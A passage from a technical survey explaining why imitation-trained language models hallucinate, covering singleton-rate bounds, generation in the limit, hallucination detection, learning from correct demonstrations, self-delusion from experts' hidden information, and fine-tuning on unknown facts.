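The bound is useful only if we can tell how often the judge must fail. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already answered this for arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to one another, such as the fact that a certain person had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that the records contain only truths, that possible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that, after training, every such statement not in the records is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts in the records that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions. In their example, if 20%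 of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only on prediction should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the records can be used to estimate how often a model will err on facts it has never seen. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 people are famous and account for 73% of all statements about birthdays, while the other 900 share the remaining 27% equally. The records contain 1,000 statements, all true. On average, each famous person appears about seven times, while about 200 of the obscure people appear once, 33 more than once and 667 never. Statements about someone who appears only once make up 200/1,000, or 20%, of the records. Each obscure person accounts for 0.03% of all statements, so the chance that the next statement is about someone not yet mentioned is 667 × 0.03%, which is also 20%. A model that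 remembers all the records can answer correctly about the people mentioned in them, but it has to guess the birthdays of the others, and nearly all its guesses are wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people; 60% of the people the model has read about appear only once. The example also uses only the leading term of the theorem's bound on the error rate. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about 2.4 with 1,000 examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It falls to 0.12 with a million examples and 0.015 with a hundred million. With enough data the bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above the singleton rate, the share of examples about something that appears only once.

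The guesses about unmentioned people are honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, since the model considers no other date more likely than the one it gives. It also doesn't help much if the recorded speakers sometimes say they don't know, a case the theorem covers by counting only actual answers as singletons. A model that declines as often as the speakers did still answers the remaining questions, including those about people it has never read about.

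The result does not cover facts that the records repeat. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing. Publications usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, and it may do so because it has too little capacity to store them all. The result also does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. Nor does the result apply to models that later training has made less calibrated, including those trained to abstain when they are unsure.

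A model can also fail on systematic facts because it is the wrong kind of program. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because the last two words are the same. If both sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time, however much correct text it was trained on.

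Some theorists make the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its training data. They argue that computer programs can be listed one after another, so one can define a standard of correct answers that every program on the list violates infinitely often. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but point out that infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. If question number i comes up with probability (1/2)^i, the infinitely many questions after the thirtieth together come up less than once in a billion times. They prove that for any standard of correctness and any distribution of questions, enough correct examples can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorises the example questions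 with their answers and returns an empty reply to any other question. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

This answers the argument about infinitely many inputs, but the singleton bound still applies. More data also lowers the singleton rate. In the example of 1,000 people, 10,000 statements would reduce it from 20% to about 1.3%. The rate will probably fall more slowly with real text, because new people and events keep appearing in it. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the entities appear only once, even as the collection grows.

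### A false account that fits every true statement

Birthdays are hard to learn because knowing one doesn't help predict the next. But even when the truth follows a simple rule, true examples may not show where the rule stops applying. Suppose a town's records contain only statements of the form "The bakery was open on this date", all of them true. One account is that the bakery opens every day, and another is that it opens only on weekdays. If the weekday account is right, every record will fit both accounts, however many records there are. A learner could assume the weekday account and switch if a weekend date ever appeared. It would end up with the right account either way, but the records would never have shown that "The bakery was open on Sunday" is false.

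A million records without a Sunday would be strong evidence that the bakery is closed on Sundays if the learner knew how often people mention Sunday openings. It cannot learn this from true statements alone, since the bakery might open on Sundays without anyone writing it down until later. The example has the same structure as one in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), where the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The paper uses a framework that Mark Gold introduced in 1967 and Dana Angluin developed in 1980. It starts with a list of candidate languages, which are sets of strings, and one of them is the target. An opponent reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal all of them. If we read the strings as statements, each candidate is an account of what is true. The learner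 can check whether a statement belongs to a given candidate, but nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. It succeeds "in the limit" if it is always right after some finite point, even if it never knows it has reached that point.

With only two candidates, a learner can identify the target in the limit, as it can for the bakery. With infinitely many, even very simple ones, identification can be impossible. For example, suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, negative and positive, and, for each whole number a, the set of whole numbers from a upwards. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2, and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", and repeats this with −2, −3, and so on. If the learner never makes the next expected guess, the opponent keeps counting upwards forever, and the learner fails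 to identify the set being listed. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the target is the set of all whole numbers, but its guess keeps changing forever.

The same learner can easily produce new members of the target by naming a number larger than any it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this contrast is general. If each candidate set is infinite and the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is an algorithm that eventually produces only unseen members of the target. After t examples, it takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples. Among the rest, it finds the candidates that lie entirely inside every surviving candidate earlier in the list. Each of these sets contains the next, and the algorithm outputs an unseen member of the last one.

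To see why this works, suppose the target is candidate number z. If an earlier candidate lacks some member of the target, the opponent eventually reveals that member, which eliminates the candidate. Once every remaining earlier candidate contains the whole target, the target belongs to the nested sequence, and every later set in the sequence lies inside it. The algorithm picks the target or one of those later sets, so everything it names is true, even though it never has to identify the target.

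### What the learner gives up

This algorithm avoids false statements by drawing on smaller and smaller subsets of the true ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw a tension here between validity and breadth, the ability to produce the full range of true statements. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this conflict is unavoidable for models that write one word or word-piece at a time, as current language models do. If no learner can identify the target from a given list of candidates, then no such model can come to produce all of the target's unseen statements and no false ones, even if the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. If breadth is not required, the chance that a model can still produce something false or already seen can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

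The reason is that a model with both validity and breadth would be a perfect test of truth. Anyone could check whether the model could produce a given statement. If it could not, and the statement was not in its training data, the statement would be false. The learner would then have examples of falsehoods as well as truths, which is enough to identify the target. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the training data include statements marked as false, a model can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list.

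Log-loss favours breadth over avoiding falsehoods, because the penalty is infinite for ruling out a statement that later appears but finite for giving some probability to falsehoods. Training by imitation therefore produces nearly the opposite of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's cautious algorithm.

The loss of breadth need not be severe, however. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a more recent algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually names at least half of the target, measured along a fixed ordering of its members. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the opponent's examples and the opponent might reveal the other half first.

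Panigrahi and colleagues also allowed a learner to keep making errors forever, as long as the fraction of its outputs that are wrong settles at or below some rate β. For every β above zero, they constructed a collection of candidates from which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. Some collections allow a rate of zero even though no learner can stop making errors, because the errors can become ever rarer without ending. For other collections, an opponent can prevent any learner from producing even one true statement. A low rate can be misleading, because a learner might repeat a few truths many times and almost never repeat a falsehood. They therefore studied learners that are forbidden to repeat themselves, and found the same hierarchy of rates.

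These collections are uncountable, so no numbered list can contain all their candidates. Arbitrary facts produce such collections. For example, suppose there are infinitely many people, each with an identity number of any length, and every way of assigning the numbers is a candidate. The opponent can wait for the learner to guess the number of a person not yet mentioned, then later reveal a different one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee does not apply here, so it does not contradict the discouraging results about birthdays.

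### Recognising a false statement

A second program could be used to detect a model's falsehoods, instead of requiring the model to avoid them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) added such a detector to the same framework in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector receives the true statements one by one and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite point, it always correctly determines whether the model produces any falsehoods. They prove that detection from true examples is possible exactly when identification is, so it is impossible for most collections of candidates.

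One direction is easy because a detector that has the target can check the model's statements against it. For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. True examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks part of the target, but they never eliminate a candidate that contains the whole target plus some falsehoods, such as the account in which the bakery opens every day. Running the detector on each candidate, in place of the model, eliminates these too, because it will eventually report that they contain falsehoods. The first candidate that fits the examples and passes the detector is the target.

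The problem becomes easy if the detector also receives false statements marked as false. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of them and, if so, reports the model as faulty. Every falsehood eventually appears with its label, so the detector eventually catches any faulty model, whatever the list of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods this takes and what happens if some labels are wrong.

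True statements can sometimes serve as these labels. For example, "The bakery was closed on Sunday" shows that a claim that it was open that day is false, provided the learner knows that the two can't both be true. If the records eventually contradicted every falsehood in this way, they would contain all the labels the detector needs. Writers deny some falsehoods, especially popular ones, but they rarely deny claims that nobody has made, and a model's inventions are often claims of that kind.

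### Learning from correct answers to questions

Many questions have a large number of correct answers, and a user needs only one. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method or wording. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator, and must then answer new questions correctly. The learner receives no scores and never finds out whether its own answers are right.

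Imitation is known to work in this setting if the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small, known class of policies. But this requires a model of how particular people choose among correct answers, including their style and wording. Joshi, Li and colleagues assume only that the learner has a set R of possible standards of correctness that includes the true one. A standard specifies which answers to each question are correct. Even if R is small, imitation can fail, because a demonstrator who is always correct may choose among the correct answers in endless ways.

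Their first counterexample has infinitely many questions, with 0 and 1 as the only possible answers. By one standard only 0 is ever correct, and by the other both answers always are. The first standard is the true one, so every demonstration is 0. Suppose a learner considers every policy whose answers are all correct by one of the two standards, and picks one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. One policy that ties for the highest probability answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question. If nearly all future questions are new, that policy is wrong nearly every time. As with the bakery, the true examples never rule out the more permissive standard.

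This failure depends on an unlucky choice between policies that fit equally well, and a real neural network would probably answer 0 throughout. Their second result doesn't depend on a tie. The learner considers just one policy for each standard, which picks uniformly among the answers that standard accepts. Suppose a single question has 200 possible answers. The true standard accepts 101 of them, and a false standard accepts 100, of which only one is correct. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The policy for the false standard gives it a probability of 1/100, and the policy for the true standard gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimum log-loss, therefore selects the false standard, whose likelihood advantage grows with more demonstrations. The resulting policy is right 1% of the time.

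A flexible language model would also avoid this failure, by learning to repeat the answer it saw. The two results therefore show only that correct demonstrations and a simple standard of correctness do not guarantee that the policy with the best log-loss is truthful. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers may still work in practice.

Joshi, Li and colleagues then give a different learner that does have a guarantee under the same conditions. It works as follows:

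1. Give every standard in R a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up, for each possible answer, the weights of the standards that accept it. Give the answer with the largest total.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and remove every standard that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining standard that rejects the learner's own answer. Leave the others unchanged, and go on to the next question.

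Step 4 gives more weight to standards that disagree with the learner, even though nobody has said that its answer was wrong. This never raises the total weight above its starting value of |R|, the number of standards. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the standards that accept its answer and reject the demonstrator's, which step 3 removes, have at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The true standard always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so it is never removed, and its weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, however many questions it answers.

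With 1,024 standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. Without the doubling, a simple majority vote among the standards that fit the demonstrations can make more than 500. In both counterexamples, the learner answers correctly from the start, because the demonstrator's answer is the only one that both standards accept.

To turn this algorithm into a fixed policy, the developer runs it once through m demonstrations. For each new question, the policy picks a random point in that run and answers as the algorithm would have at that point. Its expected error is at most log₂|R|/m, or 1% with 1,024 standards and 1,000 demonstrations. If the policy may offer three answers and only one needs to be right, a variant of the algorithm makes at most five mistakes instead of 10, but someone then has to pick out the right answer.

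The algorithm uses no reward signal and no feedback on its own answers. Besides the record, it uses the set R, which amounts to a lot of prior knowledge about what correctness could be. If a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters defines the standard, log₂|R| can be as large as 32 million, which still gives a meaningful bound with enough data. But the algorithm as written would have to keep a weight for every possible setting of those parameters, which no computer could do.

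### What the learner has to do

Log-loss trains a model to match the distribution its examples came from, which is unnecessary for telling the truth and sometimes impossible. Joshi, Li and colleagues illustrate this with infinitely many questions to which every answer is correct. A learner that knows this can answer perfectly without any data, but no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce a particular demonstrator's choices. With birthdays, matching the distribution means spreading probability over dates for people the model has never read about, and sampling from those probabilities produces false birthdays.

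Producing some true statement is much easier, but mainly when the speaker can choose the topic or when many answers would do. A question about one person's birthday has only one right answer. For 1,000 people there are 365^1,000 possible standards of correctness, so a guarantee that limits mistakes to log₂ of that number allows about 8,500 mistakes. Such a guarantee is useless for 1,000 people, which agrees with Kalai and Vempala's bound. The guarantee is more useful in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a fairly compact rule separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

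To recognise a falsehood, a learner has to know what the facts rule out, and true examples may never show this. A few labelled falsehoods can be enough to teach it. In the earlier example, one statement that the bakery was open on a Sunday, marked as false, would eliminate the account in which it opens every day.

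## Copying someone who knows more than the model does

Records usually show what people said but not how they knew it. A helpline adviser may have the caller's file open, and someone who names a paper's author has probably seen its title page. The file and the title page are hidden information, because they influenced what the demonstrator said but do not appear in the record. Even if every recorded statement is true, the model runs into trouble when it has to speak in the demonstrator's place without that information.

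The fast-food assistant that Ortega and colleagues imagined imitates employees who could see the menu, but it cannot see the menu itself. Its first answer about cheeseburgers is therefore a guess, which it then treats like an employee's statement. This self-delusion does not explain every turn of the dialogue, since the assistant's later answer about tacos should count as evidence too, but a simpler game isolates the error.

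### A prize or a frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box the expert opens, and o what is inside. The model learns from many records of a and o, but the records don't include θ. The expert finds the prize in every record, half the time in box 1 and half the time in box 2.

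The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being chosen, and once the expert has chosen box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. Suppose the model then takes the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, adds the choice to the history, and predicts the contents. The history looks the same as when the expert chose, so the model again predicts a prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is now 1/2.

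Ortega and colleagues trace the error to one factor in Bayes' rule. There are two ways to update the belief about θ after an action and an observation:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that the values for the different θ still have to be divided by their sum. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were the case. It is included when the expert acted, because the expert's choice depended on θ. When the model acted, the factor has to be left out, because the model had no access to θ and its choice was equally likely wherever the prize was. Until the box is opened there is no observation either, so the belief stays at 1/2.

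Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about what its author knew, while intervening, written do(a), means treating it as a choice that carries no such evidence. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. If the farmer finds the sprinkler running, she learns something about the season, and therefore about how much it has rained. If she turns it on herself, she learns nothing about the season, but the pavement still gets slippery.

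The model can therefore still learn from the effects of an intervention. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula fails because the expert never found a frog and the model had assigned this outcome zero probability.

### A five-armed bandit

In a longer game, the model can receive evidence of its mistakes and still become more likely to repeat them. Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit, a game like a row of five slot machines, called arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The payouts appear in the record as ordinary observations, and the model isn't trained to collect them.

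Suppose the model starts with a belief of 20% in each arm, picks arm 3, and gets no payout. If it conditions on its choice, arm 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each of the other four has 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The belief that arm 3 is best is then

0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 33%.

If it intervenes, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the belief is

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%.

Conditioning makes the failure count in favour of arm 3, when it should count against it. The missing payout is three times as likely if another arm is best, but an expert who knows that arm 3 is best is six times as likely to choose it as one who knows that another arm is best. Each failure therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm.

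| Failed pulls of arm 3 in a row | Belief in arm 3 when conditioning | Belief in arm 3 when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method, all with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model conditioned on its actions, it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run, although that arm seldom paid out. In another run it settled on arm 2. It found arm 1 only in the third, apparently because it happened to try that arm early. When the model intervened, it tried several arms in every run and chose arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Three runs are only an illustration, but a model that conditions on its actions can settle on the wrong arm because, once it is convinced that arm 3 is best, it chooses that arm 60% of the time, as the expert would,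 and these choices strengthen the belief faster than the poor payouts weaken it.

### From choosing a box to making a statement

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with language. A user asks a model about a research paper. The model is unsure who wrote it and happens to name Maxwell. It is now continuing a text that says Maxwell is the author, and in the training data, people who named an author usually had grounds for doing so. The model may therefore go on as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

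To put numbers on this, suppose there are ten equally likely authors, and that recorded writers who name an author are right 95% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other nine. Before the model answers, Maxwell has a probability of 10%. If it conditions on its own answer, this becomes

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05/9) = 95%.

If the model intervenes, the probability stays at 10%. If the user then asks whether Maxwell really wrote the paper, a conditioning model will probably say yes. If we take the 95% as the model's belief, that answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, although the model has learned nothing about the paper.

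In this example, the new belief equals the accuracy of the recorded writers. It would rise only to 40% if the writers were careless and right 40% of the time, but to 100% with the perfectly truthful records of the previous section. A model trained on those records that picked a birthday from 365 equally likely dates would become certain of the date as soon as it wrote it down. Removing false statements from the data therefore makes this error worse, unless the model also learns enough facts that it no longer has to guess.

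Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small transformer that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. The recorded experts knew the whole code. Ten switch positions were the same in every game, while the other five changed at random, so the model could learn only the ten. The experts always opened the lock on the first attempt, so the model learned to predict that it would open after one attempt, even when that attempt was the model's own guess. The researchers measured delusion as the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock would open, where zero is a perfect match. Delusion was 1.39 after imitation and fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts.

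Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. In real text, people also guess aloud and correct themselves, so a language model could learn to give tentative statements less weight. That would help only if the model phrased its own guesses tentatively, and imitating well-informed people does little to teach it to do so.

### Guessing and withholding

Self-delusion concerns what a model does after it guesses, but imitation also affects whether it guesses at all. Suppose that helpline advisers can see each caller's file and need to ask a clarifying question in only 5% of calls. A model trained on the transcripts does not have the files, so it should ask much more often. But a model that predicts the advisers as well as possible will still ask in only 5% of calls and give definite advice in the rest.

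The probability of an action, given what the model has seen so far, is

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) × P(θ),

where θ now stands for the contents of the file. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing an imaginary file from those that fit the call, and then advising the caller as confidently as someone who had read it. Intervening does not change this. Ortega and colleagues point out that their corrected method does the same thing at every step. It draws a value of θ from its current belief and acts as the expert would if that value were true, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. This is a good way to explore slot machines, because the payouts soon expose a wrong guess. A caller who acts on advice from an imaginary file may never ring back.

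The opposite happens if the demonstrator knows less than the model. If advisers often had to say that they would look something up, the model will say so just as often, even when it could have answered at once. This is usually less dangerous than guessing, but it wastes time and makes the model look more ignorant than it is. The same model can make both mistakes, since a demonstrator may know more than the model about some subjects and less about others.

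The person being copied can have more skill than the model, even when both have the same facts. An accountant who is quick at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic would copy this habit and make errors the accountant would not, even with the same figures. The failure is hard to notice because the log-loss is as low as it can be without the missing information, and the answers sound well informed.

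John Schulman, then at OpenAI, applied this argument in 2023 to the fine-tuning that turns a predictor into an assistant, in which the model imitates answers written by people. The Decoder reported an example in which the fine-tuning data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model did not learn about the film in its initial training, this example trains it to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer. Examples whose answers are wrong given what the model has learned can instead train it to withhold information.

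In Schulman's version, whether an example does harm depends partly on the model. Training on the same true answer is harmless if the model knows the film, but teaches it to guess if it does not. A fact-checker would approve the answer in either case. Ideally, the answers should match what the model knows, but the people who write them cannot see what it knows. According to Schulman, the problem also exists when other models generate the fine-tuning data.

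### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The newest controlled test supports this account. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took answers that volunteers had written for an open assistant project, split them into separate claims, and checked which claims a four-billion-parameter base model already knew. They asked the model five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer that agreed with it and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted it.

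They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. Each training set contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of known claims in the answers varied. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
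|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three versions had seen the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 biographies and another only four. A plausible reason is that when the training answers contained only known claims, the examples consistently paired knowing with answering and not knowing with refusing. Unknown claims in the answers made this pattern less consistent, and having half of them unknown did about as much harm as having all of them unknown. However, the most accurate version also made the fewest true claims. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the supported share was 84.7% for the version trained only on known claims and about 79% for the other two.

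The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with only known claims were somewhat longer. It still isolates the gap in knowledge better than a comparison of different datasets would. The method does not need anyone to check the claims against the world, but it does need a test of what this particular model knows, which is missing from the record and which a stronger model has to grade. Becker and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, replacing people's factual answers with the base model's own. This did not improve accuracy, presumably because those answers contained claims the base model had made up.

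A test from a few months earlier points to a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. They tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Its accuracy reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

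Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers reduced it by at most four. Names that mixed the two types fell in between. The type of name should not have mattered if the model had simply learned to answer without knowing, so these results suggest that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

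Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained only the model's attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old facts stayed at 93%. The training data included the same unknown answers as before, so training on them was not enough to cause the damage.

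But the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measured lost knowledge. Schulman's argument concerns questions to which the model never knew the answer. The refusals that Becker and colleagues measured are more relevant to that argument, and they changed as it predicts. Fine-tuning on unknown facts probably both makes a model forget facts it knew and teaches it to guess. The random identifiers are an imperfect test of Schulman's argument, though, because a model might learn to guess about strange codes without guessing more about cities.

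Demonstrations can also teach unwarranted confidence when the demonstrator knows no more than the model. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning five models on 800 of their own mathematical solutions, generated to contain no expressions of doubt. All the solutions were correct, but every model then scored lower on a mathematics competition. The strongest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Expressing doubt apparently helped the models notice and correct their errors. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found that training on a model's own outputs can suppress expressions of doubt, and warns that this may lead to confident wrong answers.

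### What changes the size of the error

Training on more records of the same kind does not remove self-delusion. In a variant of the box game, both boxes start empty and a host puts the prize in whichever box the player chooses. Anyone who picks box 1 should then expect a prize, and a model that predicts one with certainty is right. Yet the records of this game are identical to those of the original, with half showing a prize in box 1 and half in box 2. The model therefore cannot learn from them whether the choice depended on the prize or the prize on the choice. Ortega and colleagues make the same point with this reversal of cause and effect, and conclude that a learner needs to know the causal structure before it can work out what its own action implies.

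A larger model does not help either, because the error does not come from poor prediction. In the box game, the model makes the error even though it predicts the expert perfectly. Douglas and colleagues attribute the problem to the structure of the data, and Ortega and colleagues add that it would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and observations.

The same limit applies in work on robots and scheduling. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains a simulated robot to search for objects in a building, notes that the best possible imitator matches the expert's actions averaged over whatever the imitator cannot see. If the expert knows where the object is, the imitator learns an average of routes to different places, with no reason to prefer any of them. The study therefore uses an expert that ignores the contents of rooms it has not yet seen. In *Imitation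 Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), an expert that decides which patients to accept can see who will arrive later. Imitating this expert degrades the learner's performance, however well it learns, because it has to decide without that knowledge.

The error shrinks as the observations reveal more of what the demonstrator knew. Suppose that in the box game both the records and the model's own games include a hint that names the right box with probability r. The imitator follows the hint with probability r, because that is how often the expert's choice agreed with it. It then succeeds with probability r² + (1 − r)² but still predicts success with certainty. Its true chance of success is 50% if the hint is worthless, 82% if the hint is right 90% of the time, 98% if it is right 99% of the time, and 100%, as predicted, if it is always right.

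Informative feedback after an action also helps. If the best slot machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, one failure on arm 3 would lower a conditioning model's belief in that arm from 20% to 7%. Treating the action as an intervention would lower it to about 1%, so the conditioning model is still biased, but its belief now moves in the right direction. In a conversation, a document that settles the question can provide this feedback.

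When there is no hidden information, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because a model that can see θ learns nothing more about θ from its own action. *RAIL* (2026) supports this with experiments on imitation between artificial agents. Four imitation methods did poorly when the student saw less than its teacher, but all four equalled or approached the teacher's performance in all four environments when the student received matching information.

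A developer might instead try to get better actions by asking for success, for example by starting a text with a statement that the answer below is correct, but this does not supply the missing information. Every record in the box game ends with a prize, so asking for a game that ends with a prize still leaves the model choosing at random. Ortega and colleagues treat the choice of a goal as another action, and conditioning on it can also give false information about θ.

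Asking a model for success can even lead it to make worse choices than it otherwise could. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Starting with a heart wins half the time, regardless of later choices. Starting with a diamond wins if and only if the player also chooses diamonds in the next two rounds. Players who choose at random do so only a quarter of the time after a first diamond, so two thirds of their winning games begin with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked for a winning game will usually start with a heart, even though it would have chosen the remaining diamonds correctly after starting with one. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden factor here is the player's later behaviour, and the model's first choice reflects the later play of the people in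 its records, which is worse than its own would be.

### Predicting one's own actions together with the world

All these learners consider only a narrow range of explanations for their records. A learner that considered every computable explanation of the whole history, including its own actions, might discover that its actions are uninformed. We can test this idea mathematically using the theory of universal artificial intelligence, whose central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, which amounts to treating them as interventions.

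In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version that predicts actions and observations as one sequence, as a language model does. Its starting beliefs, or prior, cover all programs that could generate such a sequence. A hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's own actions well, even if it predicts the observations no better than other hypotheses do. This is the factor P(a | θ) again, in a much more general setting.

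Wyeth and Hutter proved that this agent can fail in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some infinite sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its last action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of observations falls to zero, while the probability assigned by ordinary AIXI stays above a fixed positive level. However, an adversary has to choose these actions, and no computer program could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by following its own policy.

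A small change to the prior gives a better result. The universal distribution reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. If we rescale it so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1, the agent eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it would not help a model that has one box to open or one question to answer.

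*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which joint prediction does work. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" have beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent as well as its surroundings. If an agent initially gives the true universe some weight, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents are learning at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that meet this condition while considering all computable universes, but no real computer could run them.

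The box game shows what this condition requires. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to the player not knowing where the prize is. Before the first box is opened, it predicts a prize with 99.5% probability, which is hardly an improvement. But finding a single frog rules out an informed expert, so in later games the model correctly assigns a 50% probability to a prize. A model trained only on expert records has no reason to assign even this 1% to an uninformed player. The model must also receive the results of its own choices, which a fixed set of expert records cannot provide.

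An agent that models itself in this way sometimes treats its own actions as evidence, and is sometimes right to. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI system. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention learns nothing from it about the other copy, so it defects, whereas an embedded agent takes its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. This inference is sound because the same program produces both choices. A model's random choice of box has no such connection to where the prize is.

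## Ways to remove self-delusion and what each one requires

The expert in the box game always knew where the prize was, so a model cannot use the expert's records to learn what to expect from a random choice. Most fixes for self-delusion therefore add histories in which the model itself made the choices. These fixes differ in who or what has to respond to those choices.

### Counterfactual teaching

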